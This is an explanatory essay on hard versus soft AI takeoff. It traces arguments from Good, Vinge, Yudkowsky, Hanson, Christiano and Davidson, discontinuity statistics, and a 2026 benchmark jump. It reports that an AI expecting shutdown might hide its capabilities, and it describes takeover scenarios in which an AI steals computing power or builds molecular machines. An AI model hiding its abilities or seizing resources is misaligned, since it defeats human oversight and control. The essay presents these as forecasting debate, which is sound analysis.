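# Hard AI Takeoff Among the Possible Singularities, and What a Fast Transition Means for Forecasting

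## What "singularity" and "hard takeoff" mean

A technological singularity is a break in human history that some people expect technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to cause. Some expect technical progress to become extremely fast, some expect AI systems to build better AI systems in a loop, and some expect that nobody will be able to foresee events once machines are smarter than people. "Hard takeoff" is a narrower term for a transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI that is too fast for society to respond to while it happens. In a soft takeoff, the same transition takes long enough, and involves enough of society, for people to adapt along the way.

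People have used "singularity" and "hard takeoff" with overlapping and shifting meanings, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, now seldom use the word "singularity", but the arguments behind it are still in use. The oldest is about machines that design machines.

### Good's loop

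That argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's IBM research lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He predicted an "explosion" as soon as people had a machine good enough to design a better one. Machines would then take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would have to work.

I. J. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gives the version of the idea that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine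 would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Good meant the idea only partly as a warning, and he opened the paper by writing that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that many people now use "singularity" as another name for Good's explosion.

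Writers often conflate recursive self-improvement with an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up. The loop can exist for a long time without exploding. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives an example. Suppose Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10 percent faster. Google's staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day searching the web, or 0.5 percent of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05 percent of their working time, so the company's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible gain. If Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts and drove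 their cars, a 10 percent gain across all of them might make the staff close to 10 percent more productive, and the loop would begin to matter. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point past which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work.

Good's argument does not specify how long each generation of machines takes to build or how much it improves on the last. If every generation took ten years to build and test, progress could still speed up eventually, but people would have decades to respond. So an intelligence explosion can be a soft takeoff. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects roughly this. AISafety.info reports that he thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a gradual start. A hard takeoff also does not require recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the hard-takeoff view, now thinks human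 researchers may improve AI in large enough leaps to cause one before recursive self-improvement does.

### Vinge's wall

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but he declined to guess on what principles. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that ignorance his main point. His publication list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. He set out the idea in full ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described three routes besides AI: large computer networks might "wake up", people might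 join themselves to computers so closely as to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain.

Vinge argued by analogy. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speed would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals, and they would create their own successors even faster. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had felt the effect first. They used to set their grandest futures millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now led them to expect an unknowable future quite soon.

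Vinge expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace before the event happened, and automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs. But he thought the event itself might still come as a great surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who triggered it while adjusting some parameters.

Vinge pointed to an earlier use of "singularity", although people often credit him with coining the word. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge remarked that von Neumann apparently had normal progress in mind, not superhuman minds, so the word has had two meanings.

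### Three schools

By 2007, Yudkowsky was frustrated that people were mixing different ideas of the singularity. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), he sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself and speeds up, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

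The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that the future will differ in kind from anything before it once technology improves on human brains, which have produced all social and technical progress for the last hundred thousand years. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could say what a superhuman mind will do would have to be as smart as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. That is true of the moves, but a spectator who can't predict any of them can still predict that Deep Blue will win, which the strong claim would rule out.

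Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The school's strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. On this view, the process reaches superintelligence, meaning minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones, before it meets any physical limit. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 more, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...), and the process dies out. At 1.1, the total grows without limit. Whether the real average is above or below one is an empirical question, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle it.

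Although the core claims support one another, the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, this can't work, because the forecaster would have to outguess a superior mind. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, the extended curve is wrong, because progress will speed up once minds run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. These two strong claims are also in tension with each other, because the second is a prediction of a fast rise to superintelligence, and under the first nobody can predict anything about that period.

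The MIRI essay classifies views of the singularity from a partisan position, and its classification has gaps. For example, the economist Robin Hanson doesn't obviously fit anywhere in it, because he expects a jump to a much faster rate of economic growth without an intelligence explosion. Still, the essay shows that someone who says "I believe in the singularity" could mean any of several different things.

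### What would be sudden

Part of the trouble is that the schools focus on different things: AI capability, the growth rate of the economy, people's ability to predict, and society's reaction. Any of these can change suddenly while the others barely move.

Capability and economic growth are the two measures of takeoff that can most easily diverge. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky (2021), commenting on Christiano's essay passage by passage, replied that the economy could keep growing at about 5 percent a year until the very end. A superhuman system would then appear before weaker systems had time to remake factories, hospitals and law firms, and someone watching only output statistics would not see it coming. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which presents a model for comparing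 such views, describes Hanson as expecting nearly the reverse, an economy that doubles every few weeks or months without an intelligence explosion driving it.

Forecasters face the same gap when they ask for dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates technical capability from deployment in real work, and both from the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116.

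How predictable an event is also differs from how fast it happens. A total solar eclipse turns day to dusk within minutes, yet astronomers can date it centuries ahead. A gradual event can surprise people who were not paying attention.

The speed at which society reacts can change. Vinge noted that radical ideas had once taken decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination. If governments and firms learn to act faster, they may be able to keep up with a transition that would have been too fast for them in 1993.

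Hard takeoff sits between two of these. A takeoff is hard when AI capability grows faster than society reacts. The definition doesn't require the economy to boom first or forecasters to fail. Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) gives a vivid example in which a toy AI is as smart as a cow on January 1. By February 1 it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and has started building a ring around the sun.

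Alexander was responding to OpenAI's announcement that it would share its AI with everyone so that no single owner could dominate. He agreed that this made sense if AI moved slowly from below human level to above it, because there would then be many roughly equal systems, and people could adjust them until they cooperated. In a hard takeoff, he argued, the plan fails because too little time separates the first useful AI from the point at which nobody really controls the AIs any more. Testing fails too, because good behaviour in a cow-level system is weak evidence about a superhuman one, and there is little time to test the systems in between.

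### Speed, continuity and locality

Even when they concern only AI capability, arguments about takeoff tend to group together three properties. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum where much of this debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability, but an increase can have any one of these properties without the others.

The speed of a takeoff is how much calendar time the transition takes. A discontinuity is a jump well above the level that the earlier trend predicted, and growth without such a jump is continuous, however steep it gets. For example, if a measure of AI capability doubled every month, it would rise about four-thousandfold in a year. This growth would be fast but continuous, because anyone who had plotted January to March could have predicted December's level from the trend.

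Inventions can improve gradually or in sudden jumps. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as the ordinary, gradual case. Early guns were worse than crossbows, the fifteenth-century arquebus was better in some ways and worse in others, and muskets and rifles followed. Progress sped up greatly in the industrial revolution but remained continuous. Nuclear weapons were different because a fission chain reaction does not occur at all until many separate breakthroughs are in place. A programme with most of those breakthroughs would have mostly useless metal rather than a less powerful bomb. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether its progress will resemble that of guns or nuclear weapons.

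Locality describes whether one project leaves the others behind or AI advances together worldwide. A discontinuity makes a local takeoff more likely, since some project has to reach the jump first. Speed alone does not make it more likely because, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* points out, progress could accelerate evenly across all projects even in an intelligence explosion, giving none a chance to pull ahead.

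Calling a continuous takeoff "slow" has caused a good deal of confusion. Raemon's *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that newcomers take the word to mean that powerful AI is further off, when it may well be nearer. If progress is smooth, moderately good AI speeds up AI research on the way to human level, whereas in an abrupt takeoff that help arrives only towards the end. Christiano also concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because "sooner" there means sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, while people who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact to come later, as counted from today. Both claims can be right, since they measure from different dates.

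### Minutes, months or decades

According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He treated the rate of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because investors would put in more money and then because the AI would join the work. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* objects that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time, yet none of them ends up rivalling the rest of the world combined.

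Bostrom's scale is useful mainly because people have come to use "hard" and "fast" for much longer transitions. Vinge, in an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo excerpted, described a hard takeoff in which one experiment finally works and transforms the world in a matter of hours. He had in mind the Slammer worm, malicious software that spread rapidly across the internet in 2003. The cow in Alexander's example needed a month, which is already too slow for Bostrom's fast class. The LessWrong wiki defines a hard takeoff as one that takes anywhere from minutes to months. After working on a detailed scenario of the coming years, Alexander (2025) discusses in *My takeaways from AI 2027* a transition to superintelligence that might take a single year. People now commonly call that a fast takeoff, although it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

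Whether a one-year takeoff is also a hard one depends on what a society can do in a year. Governments can pass emergency measures, and a company can halt a project in an afternoon, but negotiating a treaty or working out how to test a new kind of system usually takes longer. A one-year takeoff could therefore be soft for some purposes and hard for others. Its length also depends on the starting point chosen. "Human-level" is an imprecise one because AI systems pass people at some tasks years before others, so two observers could watch the same events and disagree widely about how long the takeoff lasted.

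None of these definitions makes any of the scenarios likely. Which transition should people expect, if any? And would they see it coming?

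## The case for a sudden leap by one AI system

Yudkowsky expects one AI system to pull far ahead of everyone, including its builders, with little or no warning. He and Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for the moment when an AI takes off.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a typical case. A project at a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government builds an AI that starts a series of self-improvements that doesn't level off. The cause may be a research breakthrough or an unprecedented amount of computing power applied to existing algorithms. The AI keeps improving for a period that could last seconds or years before it becomes superintelligent. Then it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, orders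 custom proteins from online laboratories, and uses them to build molecular machines and much faster computers. After that, the world's future depends mainly on the AI's goals.

One step in this story has since happened, but in a different way. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program that people designed, became very good at predicting protein structures, and no takeoff followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's case, because he meant proteins only as an example of how intelligence could lead to physical power. His case depends on an AI making a large gain each time it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

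### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky describes that gain with k, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. He considers three possibilities for AI.

If k is below one, self-improvement peters out. Suppose an AI that spends w units of thinking on improving itself gains only log(w) units in return, as happens in many search problems. With a million units, it gains 6 (using base-ten logarithms). If it adds those 6 to its million and tries again, it gains 6.000003. With returns like these, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would.

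If k is slightly above one, AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested their discoveries. AI systems take over a growing share of the work, and growth speeds up gradually because each system contributes only a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

He himself thinks that k is well above one and that each trip round the loop is short. The length of a trip, or generation time, matters as much as k does. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made chain reaction in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An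 AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, as Fermi's reaction grew slowly, but one that rewrites its own code or rents more computers can go round the loop far faster. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour, with the returns reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared with 100-fold for one that returns 100-fold once a year.

People have so far improved their technology with brains that stayed the same, and the result has been roughly exponential growth. An AI could also improve its own intelligence, which could make growth faster than exponential. As a crude illustration, suppose that chips double in speed every eighteen months, as in Moore's law, while researchers think at a constant pace. If the researchers then start running on the chips, the next doublings take eighteen months, nine months, four and a half, and so on, and infinitely many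 of them fit into three years. Yudkowsky doesn't expect literal infinity, and he thinks better algorithms matter much more than faster chips. But he argued in the 2008 debate that a loop of this kind should either stall or grow explosively, because a gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength throughout.

The loop might also start with a system well below Good's "ultraintelligent" machine. Natural selection produced people who can write computer science papers, though it can't write one itself. Yudkowsky guesses that the necessary system lies somewhere between an improved compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) and a fast artificial von Neumann. Extra hardware could make a slow system fast enough to start the loop. For example, an AI that needs fifty years to make its planned changes might rent or steal ten thousand times as much computing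 power. Even if that made it only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years, and every later improvement would apply to all the new hardware too.

Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the total result is usually plain exponential growth. A model that includes only two of those factors and ignores diminishing returns can produce a curve that goes to infinity. The research group AI Impacts argues similarly in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Yudkowsky had no measurement of k to counter this argument. He said he could make only qualitative predictions, and his 2013 paper is largely a request for someone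 to build proper models.

### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k is large comes from fossils. If each step up in intelligence had taken ten times as much evolution as the last, progress towards humans should have slowed drastically. He says our ancestors' brain size instead grew linearly or slightly faster. Our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same layout. With steep diminishing returns, other species should also have nearly caught up while our ancestors were stuck on the next hard step. Yet only humans build computers, whereas millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

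Yudkowsky uses the arithmetic of mutations to answer the objection that much stronger selection for intelligence might have hidden the rising difficulty of improving the brain. A mutation with a fitness advantage of s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of size N, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. For a 3 percent advantage among 500,000 individuals, that means a 6 percent chance and 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the time grows to 87,500 generations. So if improvements to the brain had become tiny, evolution would have more or less stopped. Instead, it kept producing worthwhile improvements all the way up to humans, without being able to plan ahead. Engineers, who can plan, should do at least as well, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human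 level.

Hanson wrote at the end of the debate that he did not yet understand this argument. He accepted that evolution's clumsiness leaves room for better designs, but not that anyone could find many of them quickly, since a person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

Paul Christiano, who later took over the gradualist side, made a more specific objection. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their dispute, quotes him as saying that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. A few simple changes could therefore produce large gains. The account compares this to a company that designs great products for years without a sales department. Sales jump when it opens one, but only because the company had neglected them until then. AI companies want useful products from the start, so they shouldn't miss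 such easy gains.

Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are deliberately aiming for general ability, but he did not think it followed that the curve would be smooth. I think the objection damages one use of the fossils but not the other.

The leap from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about whether AI will make a similar leap. The narrower claim still holds that improvements had not become prohibitively hard by the time evolution produced humans.

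### Why one project would win

Fast progress could advance every AI project together. Knowledge spreads between countries, so the one that knows most doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the rest. When Yudkowsky was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia's at 3 percent, because China could import what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees, by contrast, never received our ancestors' genetic improvements, so the gap between them widened.

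Yudkowsky thought AI projects would be more like the chimpanzees. AI designs in 2008 differed so much that one program could rarely use another's improvements, so an AI's discoveries would compound mostly within its own project. Leading projects might also keep their work secret. A seven-day lead could then become decisive if growth during that week were fast enough. In the extreme case, where a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, a rival is unlikely to find it in that time. Even if AI systems did share their improvements, people would be left out, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

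Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right insights could ever get far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

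Robin Hanson expects intelligence to improve through lots of little things, as organisms and industries do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he contrasts these with academic fields, which people often reduce to simple essences. His 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears* adds that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare, and a foom needs all three at once. One reader replied that the first two tend to go together, since an AI able to improve itself would also make progress lumpy. That makes the combination more likely than it looks.

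Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop wasn't tight enough, because better tools made the team's work easier but didn't improve their brains.

They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was claiming that an AI could go from unimportant to taking over the world in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that it might take years to push an AI up to the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the foom itself lasted two years. Hanson said that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

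The field has since moved closer to what Hanson expected about sharing. The leading companies build broadly similar neural networks, and competitors often match a new model within months. Yudkowsky had already moved slightly towards Hanson's view by 2013, because sharing improvements had sped up the progress of open-source chess programs. But the companies keep many of their best methods secret, as Yudkowsky expected.

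### A leap that people make

By the time Yudkowsky argued with Christiano in 2021, neural networks had improved enormously without any of them redesigning itself. He now put more weight on leaps that human researchers might cause, perhaps just by making a system larger. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees with little effect, then quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who built spaceships. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as GPT-2. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the worry that most hundredfold increases may bring ordinary progress, but one may bring a system that can conquer the world.

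The other possibility, which Yudkowsky thought more likely, is a new idea. The Wright brothers, for example, built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than giving an earlier failed one four times the wingspan.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described the most extreme version of this scenario in 2025. He expects that a small group working on a new kind of AI, unlike today's language models, could reach strong superintelligence with few resources and essentially no warning, a scenario pictured as a brain in a box in a basement. Once working, such a system might go from knowing nothing about cryptocurrency to outclassing the world's experts after 24 hours of reading and playing with the code. Run at scale, it could do all the world's research and development, with hundreds of thousands of experiments going at once. Byrnes concludes that people should be working on alignment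 and test procedures now, long before the new approach looks like a path to AGI. He doesn't want safety researchers to invent this kind of AI first, because he regards inventing it as part of the problem.

Critics doubt that a small group could make this leap in secret from a basement. A learning system has to test its ideas, and testing can take a lot of equipment from the start, so the group might need enough computers and laboratories for others to notice. Others would certainly notice if the project grew to the scale of the world's whole research effort, though perhaps too late.

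Christiano generally replies to such stories that a slightly worse version usually comes first. If someone can build an impressive machine this year, someone could probably have built a less impressive but still valuable one last year. This holds best in crowded fields, where many well-funded groups are looking for every small advantage. One of Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a sudden leap is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Christiano attributes that leap to the lack of interest in the problem beforehand, and he expects far fewer such surprises with hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars going into AI. By the same reasoning, he argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

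Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean five days, not five years. A small change can also tip a feedback loop from dying out to running away, as when the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers rises from 0.999 to 1.001.

Christiano's argument is stronger where AI companies are already competing, since AI tools that speed up programming a little arrived years before anything that could replace a researcher. His reply to Byrnes is weaker, because nearly all the money is going into one kind of AI and, by Christiano's own account of AlphaGo, a jump could happen in a neglected alternative. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

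### Jumps in earlier technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to find out how often technologies jump. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump by drawing on their own knowledge, searching online and offering bounties for suggestions from the public. They ended up with 38 trends from 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length and chess programs.

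The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early. They counted a jump of more than ten years as a substantial discontinuity and one of more than a hundred as a large one. They called a jump robust if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

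Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, and twelve, or 32 percent, had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events account for all of the large, robust ones:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
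| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
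| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The 32 percent is at best an upper bound, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt to answer the same question, gives another reason for caution. A category such as robotics contains many technologies, and a jump in any one of them counts for the whole category, so the rate for a single technology must be lower.

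Two other figures are more useful for AI. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the average trend had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 3 percent over thirty years, but that such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress. To estimate whether AI will jump in a given year, a forecaster should start from 0.1 percent. A forecaster who assumes AI will eventually pass human level, and asks whether it will do so in a jump, should start nearer 14 percent, then go lower because of how the researchers chose their trends.

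The details partly support Christiano. Jumps were most common in features that weren't a technology's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles up, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Neither of the trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. On the other hand, a jump often marked the start of a new rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a discontinuity.

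The results also depend on which curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially. If their growth had been accelerating towards infinity, which fits the records of British warships rather well, it was only 11 to 13 years early. The same ambiguity would affect any AI trend that is already speeding up.

Yudkowsky distrusts any use of base rates to forecast AI. He thinks they work for events that resemble earlier ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry, Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law, and each finds his own choice obvious. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that both are extending past patterns too far. The warning is fair, but he also relies on comparisons with the past, including chimpanzees and nuclear weapons.

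### The Mythos Preview jump

A recent case shows how hard it is to identify a jump in AI. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company had been tracking its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. Until then, scores had risen steadily by about 15.7 points a year. Opus 4.6 had scored roughly 153, judging by Anthropic's chart, and Mythos Preview scored roughly 161. At the old rate, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

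Anthropic's own estimate of the new slope implies a bigger jump. If the trend bends at Opus 4.6, the rate rises to 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the old one, so two months would bring more progress than eight and a half months did before. If it bends one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the rate rises only 1.86-fold. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the chosen starting point, we can't tell from it whether the trend has changed.

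There are other reasons for doubt. The scores came partly from Anthropic's internal benchmarks, for which the company may have optimized its models. One attempt to convert the scores to the public scale found a smaller jump, but it appears to contain errors. Mythos Preview may also have been unusually large, since leaked information described a new tier of model above Opus. Announcement dates are somewhat arbitrary, and moving this one by a month or two would change the result a great deal. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which fit the earlier trend.

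Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. If so, this was a small example of what Yudkowsky came to expect, a leap that people make before AI can make one for itself, but it was nothing like a foom. Extrapolating from a single model would also have been rash. A rough conversion of the score gave Mythos Preview a time horizon of 87 hours, meaning it could complete tasks that take a skilled human that long with about a 50% success rate. If the horizon had then doubled every month, it would have passed five working years by the end of 2026, but before Mythos Preview it had been doubling about every three months.

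By AI Impacts' measure, Mythos Preview was between four and seven months early, far short of the ten-year threshold. To reach that threshold at the old rate, it would have needed a leap of about 157 points, about 20 times its actual leap. The shortfall reflects the measure as much as the model, because ten years of progress is a very large amount in a field that moves this fast. A jump of two or three years might be enough to catch everyone unprepared, but a study that counts only jumps of ten years or more would miss it.

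### What trend lines can tell a forecaster

If Yudkowsky is right, forecasters can be accurate for years and still miss the event that matters. Christiano expects steady growth that becomes very fast, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until a sudden end. They struggled to find a prediction that would distinguish their views. After three months they settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which their probabilities differed only a little.

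A smooth trend in one measure can also hide a jump in another. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, although nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The writer Gwern made a similar point about language models. Their scores at predicting text improved steadily, but nobody could tell from the numbers at which score a model would stop being a toy and become useful.

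Christiano did not think this was an adequate defense. If text prediction was the wrong measure, he said, Yudkowsky could choose another, such as the money people pay for AI or the number of jobs it does, and Christiano would predict gradual change in that too. Yudkowsky replied that these measures might not change before a superintelligence arrived. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads until then, and an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide how capable it was.

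People who know what to look for can predict some sudden jumps. Grace points out that a missile has to reach a certain speed to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted a sudden jump in how fast weapons crossed the Atlantic, even though the record for crossing it had been rising slowly. Fermi calculated that his pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and had control rods in place before his team added the 57th. Nobody has a calculation like that for AI, so a forecaster who can predict the next benchmark score quite well by extending the curve still can't tell which score comes just before the leap.

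## The case for fast but continuous growth through AI research

AI could leave people behind without any single leap. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each new system may be only slightly better than the last but take less time to develop. Paul Christiano expects something like this, and so does Tom Davidson, who builds economic models of AI progress. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, represents progress in the same way. On this view, an attentive person would see every step as the pace increased.

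Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the curve of AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Davidson's estimates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* span a wide range, and they assume that AGI arrives by 2100. He thought there was a 25 percent chance that AI would go from a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it in under a year, and a 20 percent chance that this would take more than ten years. For AI research alone, he put the chance of the same transition within a year at only 10 percent. The economy's transition looks quicker because he expects companies to automate AI research first, so progress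 has already sped up by the time AI can do a fifth of everything else.

Gradualists can be as alarmed as anyone. In November 2026, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reported that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, within a year, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down.

### Christiano's economic test

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, which makes his prediction of a slow takeoff testable. He expects AI powerful enough for the economy to grow by perhaps 50 percent a year to arrive some years before AI that can double output in a year. Nearly all of economic history has been slow in this sense. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found none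 after 3000 BC.

A smooth takeoff can still fail Christiano's test for a slow one, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out, because AI starts out as a small part of the economy. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued while the rest of the world economy stayed at $100 trillion, and the revenue counted as output, AI would have added less than 6 percent to the total after four years. World output would then double over a twelve-month period starting in the sixth year, after growing by only 47 percent in the four years before that period. Christiano's definition would make this a fast takeoff, even though AI revenue grew at a constant rate throughout.

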